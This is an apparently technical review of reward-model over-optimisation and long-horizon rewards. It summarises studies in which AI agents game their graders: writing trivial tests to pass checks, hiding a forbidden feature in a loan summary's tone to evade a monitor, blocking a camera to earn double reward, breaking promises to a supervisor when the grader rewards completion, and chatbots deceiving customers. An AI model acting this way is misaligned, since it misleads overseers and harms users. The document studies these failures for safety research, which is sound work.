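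Some reward model errors help training. Suppose an assistant gives a mediocre reply (true reward 0.5) 60% of the time, an excellent one (true reward 1) 1% of the time, and a useless one (true reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.31. Training pushes towards the mediocre reply with strength $0.60 \times 0.19 = 0.114$ and towards the excellent one with only $0.01 \times 0.69 = 0.007$, so the assistant can keep giving mostly mediocre replies for a long time. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre reply 0, the average falls to 0.01 and training promotes only the excellent reply.

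Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak in some cases. The weights depend on the starting policy, so the same reward model can get different scores for different starting policies.

### When the outcome labels are wrong

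All these tests of the reward model assume that the recorded outcome is correct. For coding agents, the outcome is whether the code passed some software tests, which can give wrong results. Shum and colleagues point out that software tests taken from real projects are often too specific, and that some have nothing to do with the problem the agent had to fix. Yao and colleagues cite studies in which tests passed wrong solutions and failed correct ones.

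SWE-bench Verified was meant to avoid this, since people had checked its tasks. But according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training. Both SWE-RM and Contextual Early Reward rely on this benchmark for their main results. Faulty tests and leaked problems distort comparisons between agents that start from the same model less than they distort absolute scores, because they affect all of the agents. SWE-RM's advantage also appeared on four other benchmarks. Faulty tests could still matter when agents differ by only two or three points.

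Wrong labels also distort the checks on a reward model. Suppose tests reject 10% of correct solutions and accept 5% of wrong ones, and half of all solutions are correct. A perfect judge of correctness would have an AUC of only 0.93 against these labels. It would also look overconfident, because among solutions with a true 90% chance of being correct, only $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 81.5\%$ would pass. A model that had learned to predict the test results, including their errors, would score better on both AUC and calibration.

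Labelling mistakes do more harm when they follow a pattern. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no agent had solved, since these often had unfair tests, and they expect a large and varied dataset to average out much of the remaining noise. That is reasonable for random mistakes. But if the tests consistently reject solutions that use a different function name, the reward model will learn to penalise those solutions, and more data will reinforce the error. Testing the reward model on held-out data can't expose the problem because those labels contain the same mistake.

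If the subscription company's database records an expired bank card as a cancellation, the model will learn that customers with old cards are unhappy. The company can find such errors by reading a sample of the cases where a confident prediction differs from the recorded outcome. It would also have to read some cases where the two match, because a model that has learned the database's mistakes will reproduce them.

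## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against the model?

The candidate with the highest prediction tends to be worth less than predicted, even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose a developer has 100 candidates whose true values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's prediction for each one is the true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. The highest of the 100 predictions is about 3.55 on average, but the true value of that candidate averages about 1.77.

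That candidate came first partly because it was good and partly because its error was favourable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the effect. If the true value $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normal with mean zero, then among candidates with a prediction of $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = c\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

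Both variances are 1 here, so on average half of any prediction is true value and half is luck. Halving every prediction therefore calibrates the model. The order of the candidates stays the same, so the developer picks the same one, but now correctly expects a true value of 1.77 on average.

| Candidates | Highest raw prediction | True value of the one picked | True value if the model were perfect |
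|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Recalibration doesn't recover the value lost to noise, which is the gap between the last two columns. But with this kind of error, the true value keeps rising as the number of candidates grows.

### Why recalibration stops working

Halving works because every candidate comes from the same source as the data used to find the factor of one half, but training a policy changes that source. Suppose that some of last year's conversations had a calibrated prediction of 0.90. In 98% of them, the assistant had solved the customer's problem, and 91% of those customers renewed. In the other 2%, it had pleased the customer by promising a discount that did not exist, and half of those customers renewed. The overall renewal rate is 90%, which matches the prediction.

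A new assistant that has learned to always make the false promise will also score 0.90, but only half of its customers will renew. No correction curve fitted to last year's data could prevent this, because both kinds of conversation have the same score and so get the same correction. Calibration depends on the mix of trajectories that receive each score, and training the policy changes that mix.

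### Four causes of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant to separate the reasons a proxy fails when a policy is optimised hard against it. The taxonomy applies to the subscription company as follows.

| Cause | Example | Effect on renewals as training continues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The model overrates some replies because a few customers happened to renew after them | They rise, but less than predicted |
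| Rare regions without data | The false promise, which last year's assistant almost never made | They can fall |
| Broken causal links | Customers with free time chat for longer and renew more often, so the assistant prolongs chats | They stay flat, or fall if long chats annoy people |
| Deliberate exploitation | The assistant works out what the reward model responds to and writes that | They can fall, and the assistant may look good in tests |

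*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show how quickly rare outputs can come to dominate a policy. The policy produces a bad output with a small probability $\epsilon$ and a good one otherwise. The good output has a true reward of 0 and the bad one has a true reward of −1. The reward model scores the good output correctly but gives the bad one $+1$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the mean squared error on the policy's own outputs is only 0.004.

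Training with a penalty on KL divergence has a known ideal result. From a starting policy $\pi_0$ and a reward $f$, it leads to

$$\pi_f(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{\eta f(x)}$$

where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty and so harder optimisation. With $\eta = 4$, bad outputs make up 5% of the total. With $\eta = 8$ they make up 75%, and with $\eta = 10$ they make up 96%. The average predicted reward climbs towards 1 while the average true reward falls towards −1. Anyone watching the predictions would see steady progress.

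Broken causal links can mislead a policy even where data is plentiful, as in the earlier streaming example. Gao and colleagues give the case of a reward model that favours long answers because informative ones tend to be long. They expect the effect in an experiment to look much like that of noise, since the policy puts effort into something useless. Length can also mislead the policy in the way rare regions do, if answers improve with length up to the longest in the training data and get worse beyond that.

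A policy can deliberately exploit whatever is scoring it only if it can represent that scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes an escalation in which policies first exploit surface features, such as length and flattery, then fabricate plausible reasoning, then exploit the biases of a particular judge, and finally tamper with the tests or logs that the judge relies on.

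### Measuring the rise and fall

By 2022 researchers had often seen over-optimisation but had seldom measured it, because measuring it takes many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

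They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to 3.6 for $n = 100$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

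The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes the damage that builds up later. Each method has its own coefficients. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak.

| | Distance at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Distance at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $2d^*$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $\beta d^*$ | $e\,d^*$ |

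The best-of-n gain peaks at a distance of $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which one of the paper's plots mislabels as the maximum score. With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 candidates. The gain there is 1.25, and it would fall back to zero at a KL divergence of 25.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain,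 so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

These curves are averages, and the curves for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The answer with the highest proxy score out of 100 described a tornado. Its proxy score was almost four times as high, but its gold score was −0.34.

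Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, since it only slows the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes methods that train no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

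The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be hard to estimate in practice because they require true scores measured at several distances. A developer of coding agents can get those scores by running tests on a few checkpoints. The subscription company would have to let customers use each checkpoint and wait a year, and the coefficients would be out of date once it retrained the reward model.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

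Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

In their theoretical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random share $p$ of the responses relevant. For any policy, the average gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy satisfies

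$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The starting policy does not depend on the rewards, so the true rewards of its responses are normally distributed. Changing the policy by a KL divergence of $K$ can therefore raise its mean true reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, whatever information guides the change. The second bound comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ relevant ones. The maximum of $m$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, and here $m$ is about $2pM$.

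Aouad and colleagues show that a policy's gain can come within a constant factor of this limit. They compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals their full order. The policy then draws about $e^K$ of the relevant responses at random and picks the highest-ranked. The gain grows at the same rate when the comparisons are noisy.

They tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, training the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this score across training-set sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line.

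However, the fit doesn't show that the square root is the right form. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the same setting, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve did. Across all ten settings, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. The experiments also used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates ideal training, without training a policy.

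More fundamentally, the theory assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside them. The experiment used only new test prompts, so the proxies could succeed only by generalising. If the theory's assumption held strictly, there would have been no gain at all. The results are therefore better evidence for the slow growth than for the theory's explanation of it.

The limit's slow growth is a problem for a model trained on few long-run outcomes. With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the theoretical limit by only 37%, from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. The same argument applies to direct outcomes, with the number of labelled trajectories in place of $2M$. If the company knows how the year ended for 1,000 customers, and all of them are relevant to a new customer, the data can support optimisation up to a divergence of about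 6.9. If only ten are relevant, that falls to about 2.4.

A policy may keep changing after that point, but the data can't be used to determine which changes are improvements. So a company with data on few outcomes should allow its policy less divergence, and each doubling of the data justifies only about 0.7 more.

### A low test error does not guarantee a good policy

People usually defend a reward model by showing that its error on held-out data is small. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how much protection that gives. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the model's mean squared error on responses from the starting policy. Best-of-n, which samples $n$ responses and keeps the one the model scores highest, can make any response at most $n$ times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on the responses it selects can be up to $n\varepsilon^2$. The loss in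 true reward from trusting the model can then be as large as about $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$.

Suppose a model scores every reply correctly except for one in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the top score of 1. The model's root-mean-square test error is 0.01, however many replies are sampled from the policy. If no other reply gets the top score, best-of-10 returns the worthless one 0.1% of the time, best-of-1,000 9.5% of the time, and best-of-10,000 63% of the time.

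Huang and colleagues prove that this growth is real in the worst case. For any small $\varepsilon$ and almost any $n$, there is a problem in which best-of-n loses about $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their result for all methods is more general. It uses a measure of *coverage*,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the good policy the developer hopes to match. If that policy always gives a reply that the starting policy gives 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. For any method that works from the reward model's scores and the starting policy, some problem exists in which it falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$.

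These theorems assume the worst case, in which the reward model's errors fall where they do the most harm. A given model's errors may do less harm, but the pattern does occur in practice. On school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that as $n$ increased, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. The best $n$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer seldom knows for a particular prompt.

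Measuring success differently doesn't remove the problem. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures success by how often the chosen response beats another one, and finds that best-of-n is then optimal for a well-chosen $n$ but still open to reward hacking. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that methods learning directly from preferences can fail similarly. Poor choices that are rare in the data can look good by chance, and a policy can come to favour them even if it stays close to its starting point.

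Direct training is riskier than best-of-$n$ here because it has no $n$ to limit how much more likely a reply can become. In the earlier example of a 200-token reply, raising each token's probability by 5% made the whole reply about 17,000 times as likely. With a test error of 0.01, the bound on the loss is then above 1, which is uninformative for a renewal probability because it can't fall by more than 1 anyway.

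### When errors have heavy tails

A penalty on KL divergence is the standard way to keep a policy near its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, or more precisely, if its errors are *heavy-tailed*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Incomes and financial returns are common examples. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

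Suppose that under the starting policy, a predicted reward above $t$ has probability $1/t^3$ for large $t$. Predictions above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 outputs and otherwise behaves as before raises its average prediction by at least 1. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.013, because its behaviour changes so rarely. If the predictions instead followed a standard normal distribution, raising their mean by 1 would take a divergence of 0.5.

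Raising the threshold further reduces the KL divergence that the trick requires. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average prediction and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the extreme predictions are errors, such a policy is actually no better than the starting policy. "Catastrophic" therefore means that all the optimisation is wasted, although the rare outputs could also be harmful. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training may not find them.

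By contrast, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without bound if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed and has no upper limit. Similarly, the true value in the selection example kept rising with the number of candidates.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. For the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, they also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so better exploits may exist.

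If reward models have light-tailed errors, something else must explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward. A policy optimised towards large errors may produce features that people dislike. Even errors that average zero at every level of true reward can stop optimisation from improving it. Suppose a model scores very good and very bad outputs exactly, but its scores are noisy for outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1. Nearly every output that scores above 6 will then come from that middle range and have a large positive error, so its true reward can't be higher than 1.

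For the subscription company, the risk depends on what the model predicts. A renewal probability lies between 0 and 1, so it can't have heavy tails, although the small example with $\eta$ shows that a policy can still go badly wrong when the reward is bounded. Predicted revenue has no upper limit, so it can have heavy tails. Capping it would remove the extreme errors, but a large customer and an enormous one could then get the same prediction.

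### What a long horizon adds

Small changes add up over a long horizon, because the KL divergence of a whole trajectory is the sum of the divergences at its steps. If the new assistant differs from the old one by 0.05 nats per reply, the divergence over 100 replies is 5 nats, about the same as sampling 400 year-long trajectories and keeping the best. A limit that looks strict for one reply can therefore be loose for the outcome the company cares about. A long horizon also allows exploits that take several steps, none of which looks wrong alone.

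The harm also takes a long time to appear. If the company retrains its assistant every month against the same frozen reward model, it will have released 11 more assistants before the first one's renewals come in, each with more of whatever the reward model overrates. Early cancellations give some warning, but little about behaviour that pleases customers in March and makes them less likely to renew in December.

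The hardest problem is that scarce labels cover few strategies. Suppose there are ten equally common ways to please a customer dishonestly, and together they appear in one out of 1,000 conversations. On average, the company would need labels for about 29,000 conversations to see each way at least once.

Dandapanthula and colleagues measured this kind of shortage in a trivia task. A language model answered questions after a user stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. They calculated exactly that ideal training against the judge would raise the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. They then corrected the judge wherever they had a true label. With 256 labels on the model's usual answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because almost all those labels confirmed correct answers. Labelling all 116 possible answers took more than 14,000 draws from the model.

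Which answers are labelled matters more than how many. When Dandapanthula and colleagues drew the 256 answers from a distribution that gave more weight to those the judge favoured, the error rate fell to 2.1%. With this distribution, it took 450 draws to cover all 116 answers.

The same contrast appeared when a language model wrote clinical notes from recorded consultations. Another language model acted as the judge, in place of expert reviewers, and rewarded notes for completeness, which included recording vital signs such as blood pressure. The researchers revised the judge's scoring rules using eight labelled notes and then trained the writing model. After a revision based on typical notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, while the judge's completeness score improved. After a revision based on notes the judge was likely to overrate, the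 share was 1.0%.

True labels were available on demand in both tasks. To get equivalent labels, the subscription company would have to treat real customers in ways it suspects are bad and wait a year for the results.

### Training can make a model side with its grader

A policy finds most flaws in a reward model by trial and error. A capable language model can also reason about what its grader, the process that scores it, is likely to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning strengthens this tendency, using checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

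Good behaviour alone can't show whether a model aims to please its grader or to help its users, because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader and users agree. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which implied that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents that implied the reverse. If both copies use the style that their documents attribute to the grader, the grader's preference is driving the choice. The documents have to give users the opposite preference, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it and adopt the style to help them.

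Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership more than earlier ones did. Preferences changed much less in comparisons that left out the grader. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

In a higher-stakes test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking that promise.

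| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken when it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the other checkpoint when it believed honesty would be rewarded, but far less honest when it believed honesty would not be. An evaluation that visibly rewards honesty would therefore have made the late checkpoint look like the better model.

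Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests followed the grader more than the original version did. The gap between copies was 86 percentage points, up from 33 for the original.

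Siding with the grader is different from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's own summary, gives the example of a model that skips difficult tests out of habit, with no representation of a grader. Conversely, a model that acts only on what its grader rewards will behave well for as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

The honesty result compares only two checkpoints of one training run, and safety training might have changed both. The graders in the documents also scored code, and the study didn't test a model trained to predict a distant outcome. Still, a long-horizon reward model is also a grader, and its mistakes take a year to appear. If an assistant learns that its score depends on how satisfied customers sound, it can aim for that directly, in kinds of conversation that no past customer had.

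## Should the long-run judgement rest on foresight or on realised outcomes?

One reason to base rewards on what actually happened is that some failures don't show in the conversation. Suppose the subscription company's assistant tells a customer that a refund is on its way but never arranges one. A supervisor who reads only the conversation will probably approve, but one who checks a month later will not, because no money has arrived.

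Suppose the assistant persuades customers in March to turn off their payment emails, and in October moves them to automatic renewal. Customers who still got the emails would notice and cancel, so the second step works only because of the first. Retention rises, and training on a reward based on retention reinforces both steps. A supervisor who had to approve the March message in advance might have asked how it would help the customer.

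Each worry has led to a training method. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that agents learn to cheat over several steps when their rewards depend on outcomes, so an overseer should judge the long-run effects of each action before the agent takes it. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot can sway evaluators' predictions, so evaluators should see the consequences, at least simulated ones, before they give feedback.

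### How MONA works

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a high return depends on at least two steps that would not have been enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such strategies because it gives early actions credit for later rewards. In situation $s_t$, it favours the action

$$\arg\max_a \left( r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\right] \right)$$

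MONA removes the sum of later rewards and puts an approval term in its place:

$$\arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a) \right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may do research or ask the agent to explain itself, but must not look at what the action led to. In the example, the March message is rewarded only with the approval it gets in March, whatever happens in October.

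Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram of the training process to prove that training gives a MONA agent no incentive to control later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer. It might also pursue a long-term scheme for some other reason, such as a goal it acquired earlier in training.

### Three places to cheat

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which cheating was possible. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, ordinary training and MONA had the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

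In the programming environment, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, its test used a list that was already in order, so code that returned the list unchanged would pass. The MONA agent earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both results held across ten runs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it, and they think this may have affected what it tried.

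The loan environment tested whether an agent would hide its reasoning. The agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent earned 1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

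The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It described similar finances in a gloomier tone when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh, and then based its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and the same change didn't affect its performance. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still avoided them, so the monitor's penalty can't be the main reason for the concealment. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

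The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects the box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in for two rewards. The approval came from the value function of a policy that did the task as intended. An agent that optimised one step at a time never learned to block the camera, while agents with longer horizons did. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without cheating. In a separate test, MONA also trained the cheating out of an agent that began by cheating every time.

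### From pure foresight to pure outcome

Approval can come from many sources, and Farquhar and colleagues rank six of them, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer sets the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Gives no credit to good plans the overseer can't follow |
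| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a cheat will pay and approve it |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a cheat |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | Removes only cheats that rely on things the simulator leaves out |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the result | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

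They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and their main experiments used this kind of approval. They also tested a version of the fourth in the loan environment. A frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. Although the agent was still optimising a single step, it again learned to convey nationality through tone.

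That is the paper's only direct test of approval based on outcomes. Its other comparisons changed how far back rewards were credited to earlier actions, so the evidence for short horizons is stronger than the evidence against judging by outcomes. The loan reward was also deliberately biased. If it had rewarded fair decisions, the agent would have gained nothing by relaying the applicant's nationality.

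A long-horizon reward model is closest to the third option. It predicts an outcome before it happens, but it learned what to predict from past outcomes. If last year's customers stayed longer after turning off their payment emails, the model will give the March message a high score, regardless of why they stayed. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same problem with a prediction market for loans. Traders who spot the hidden nationality will bet that the application will score well, and the overseer will reward the cheat without knowing about it.

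In a companion post, *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept prediction markets as a source of approval but rule out step-by-step rewards worked out backwards from outcomes. A model fitted to past renewals seems to produce the kind of reward they rule out. Scoring one reply at a time with it would still preserve MONA's myopia, since the assistant would get no credit in March for a higher score in October.

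An agent trained with MONA won't learn an excellent strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and top players at first took for a blunder. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that simply lists the expected answer to each test. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect cheating and correct the reward.

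### A learned overseer in place of an ideal one

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, which no real overseer would have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on sampled trajectories. One estimates the probability that an action belongs to intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belongs to cheating. The approval is the difference:

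$$r^A(s,a) = \hat P(\text{intended} \mid s,a) - \hat P(\text{cheating} \mid s,a)$$

The best run used sigmoid recalibration and a horizon of one step.

| Training | Training steps | Cheated | Behaved as intended | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | about 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | about 1,000,000 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 1,536 | 0% | 11.9% | about 88% |

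The figures in the first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, not from new training runs.

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because the agent had hardly learned to do anything. An episode lasts up to 50 steps, so 1,536 steps is about 31 full-length episodes, and Heath's longest runs, at 3,072 steps, are about 61. Cheating is also harder than the real task, since the agent has to block the camera and then get both boxes into the hole. An agent that seldom pushes in even one box would rarely cheat, even if the learned approval rewarded cheating. Ordinary training might also show no cheating after 1,536 steps, so a fair comparison would give every method the same number of steps.

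Heath acknowledges most of this and adds that most settings were run only once. With longer training, the agent might learn the task, or it might start to cheat. A learned approval signal is still a learned reward, so a policy can over-optimise it even with a horizon of one step.

Even if a million-step run succeeded, a more basic problem would remain. One of the classifiers learned to recognise cheating from examples, but MONA is meant to prevent cheating that nobody knows how to recognise.

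### What RLHS adds by simulating the consequences

The case for hindsight begins with the evaluator's beliefs. After a conversation with a chatbot, a shopper has a state of mind $z^H$ and a belief $b^H$ about the state of the world $s$, such as which features a television has. Let $EU(s,z^H)$ be the shopper's expected utility once they act. Liang and colleagues define the *foresight value* as the utility that the shopper expects:

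$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b^H(\cdot\mid z^H)}\left[EU(s,z^H)\right]$$

The *hindsight value* replaces the shopper's belief with that of a world model, $P^W$, which has its own information $z^W$:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W(\cdot\mid z^W)}\left[EU(s,z^H)\right]$$

Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If a chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, and the shopper is 95% sure of the claim, the foresight value of buying it is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$. A world model given the television's real features assigns a hindsight value of −1. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by lying, but it can't raise the hindsight value as long as the world model doesn't treat the chatbot's claims as evidence. To prevent that, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

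Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, collects feedback in four steps.

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. In each shop, the customer buys one of three products or nothing.
3. The world model reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer says which shop gave better service, and these preferences train the chatbot.

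A 70-billion-parameter language model simulated both the customer and the world, and provided 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of task. Liang and colleagues then measured true utility, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained with PPO, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

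| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback left customers almost perfectly satisfied but worse off than if they had bought nothing. Training on simulated consequences instead made their true utility positive, even when the smaller model did the simulating. The method also improved true utility in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

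The experiment with 200 real shoppers described earlier, in which the ordinary chatbot's ratings fell, also tested a chatbot trained with simulated hindsight. Its average rating was 3.69 before the shoppers learned whether the product was suitable and 3.71 afterwards. Its true utility was 0.43 and its regret rate was 23%, compared with −0.16 and 64% for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. The two chatbots' ratings were nearly identical before the outcome, so a company could not have told from immediate ratings which was better.

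### How much depends on the simulator

Hindsight covers only the consequences the evaluator sees. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one and left out a suitable $770 model. The customer bought the $950 model and it met the requirement, so the simulated outcome looked fine, but the true utility was $770/950 = 0.81$ instead of 1.

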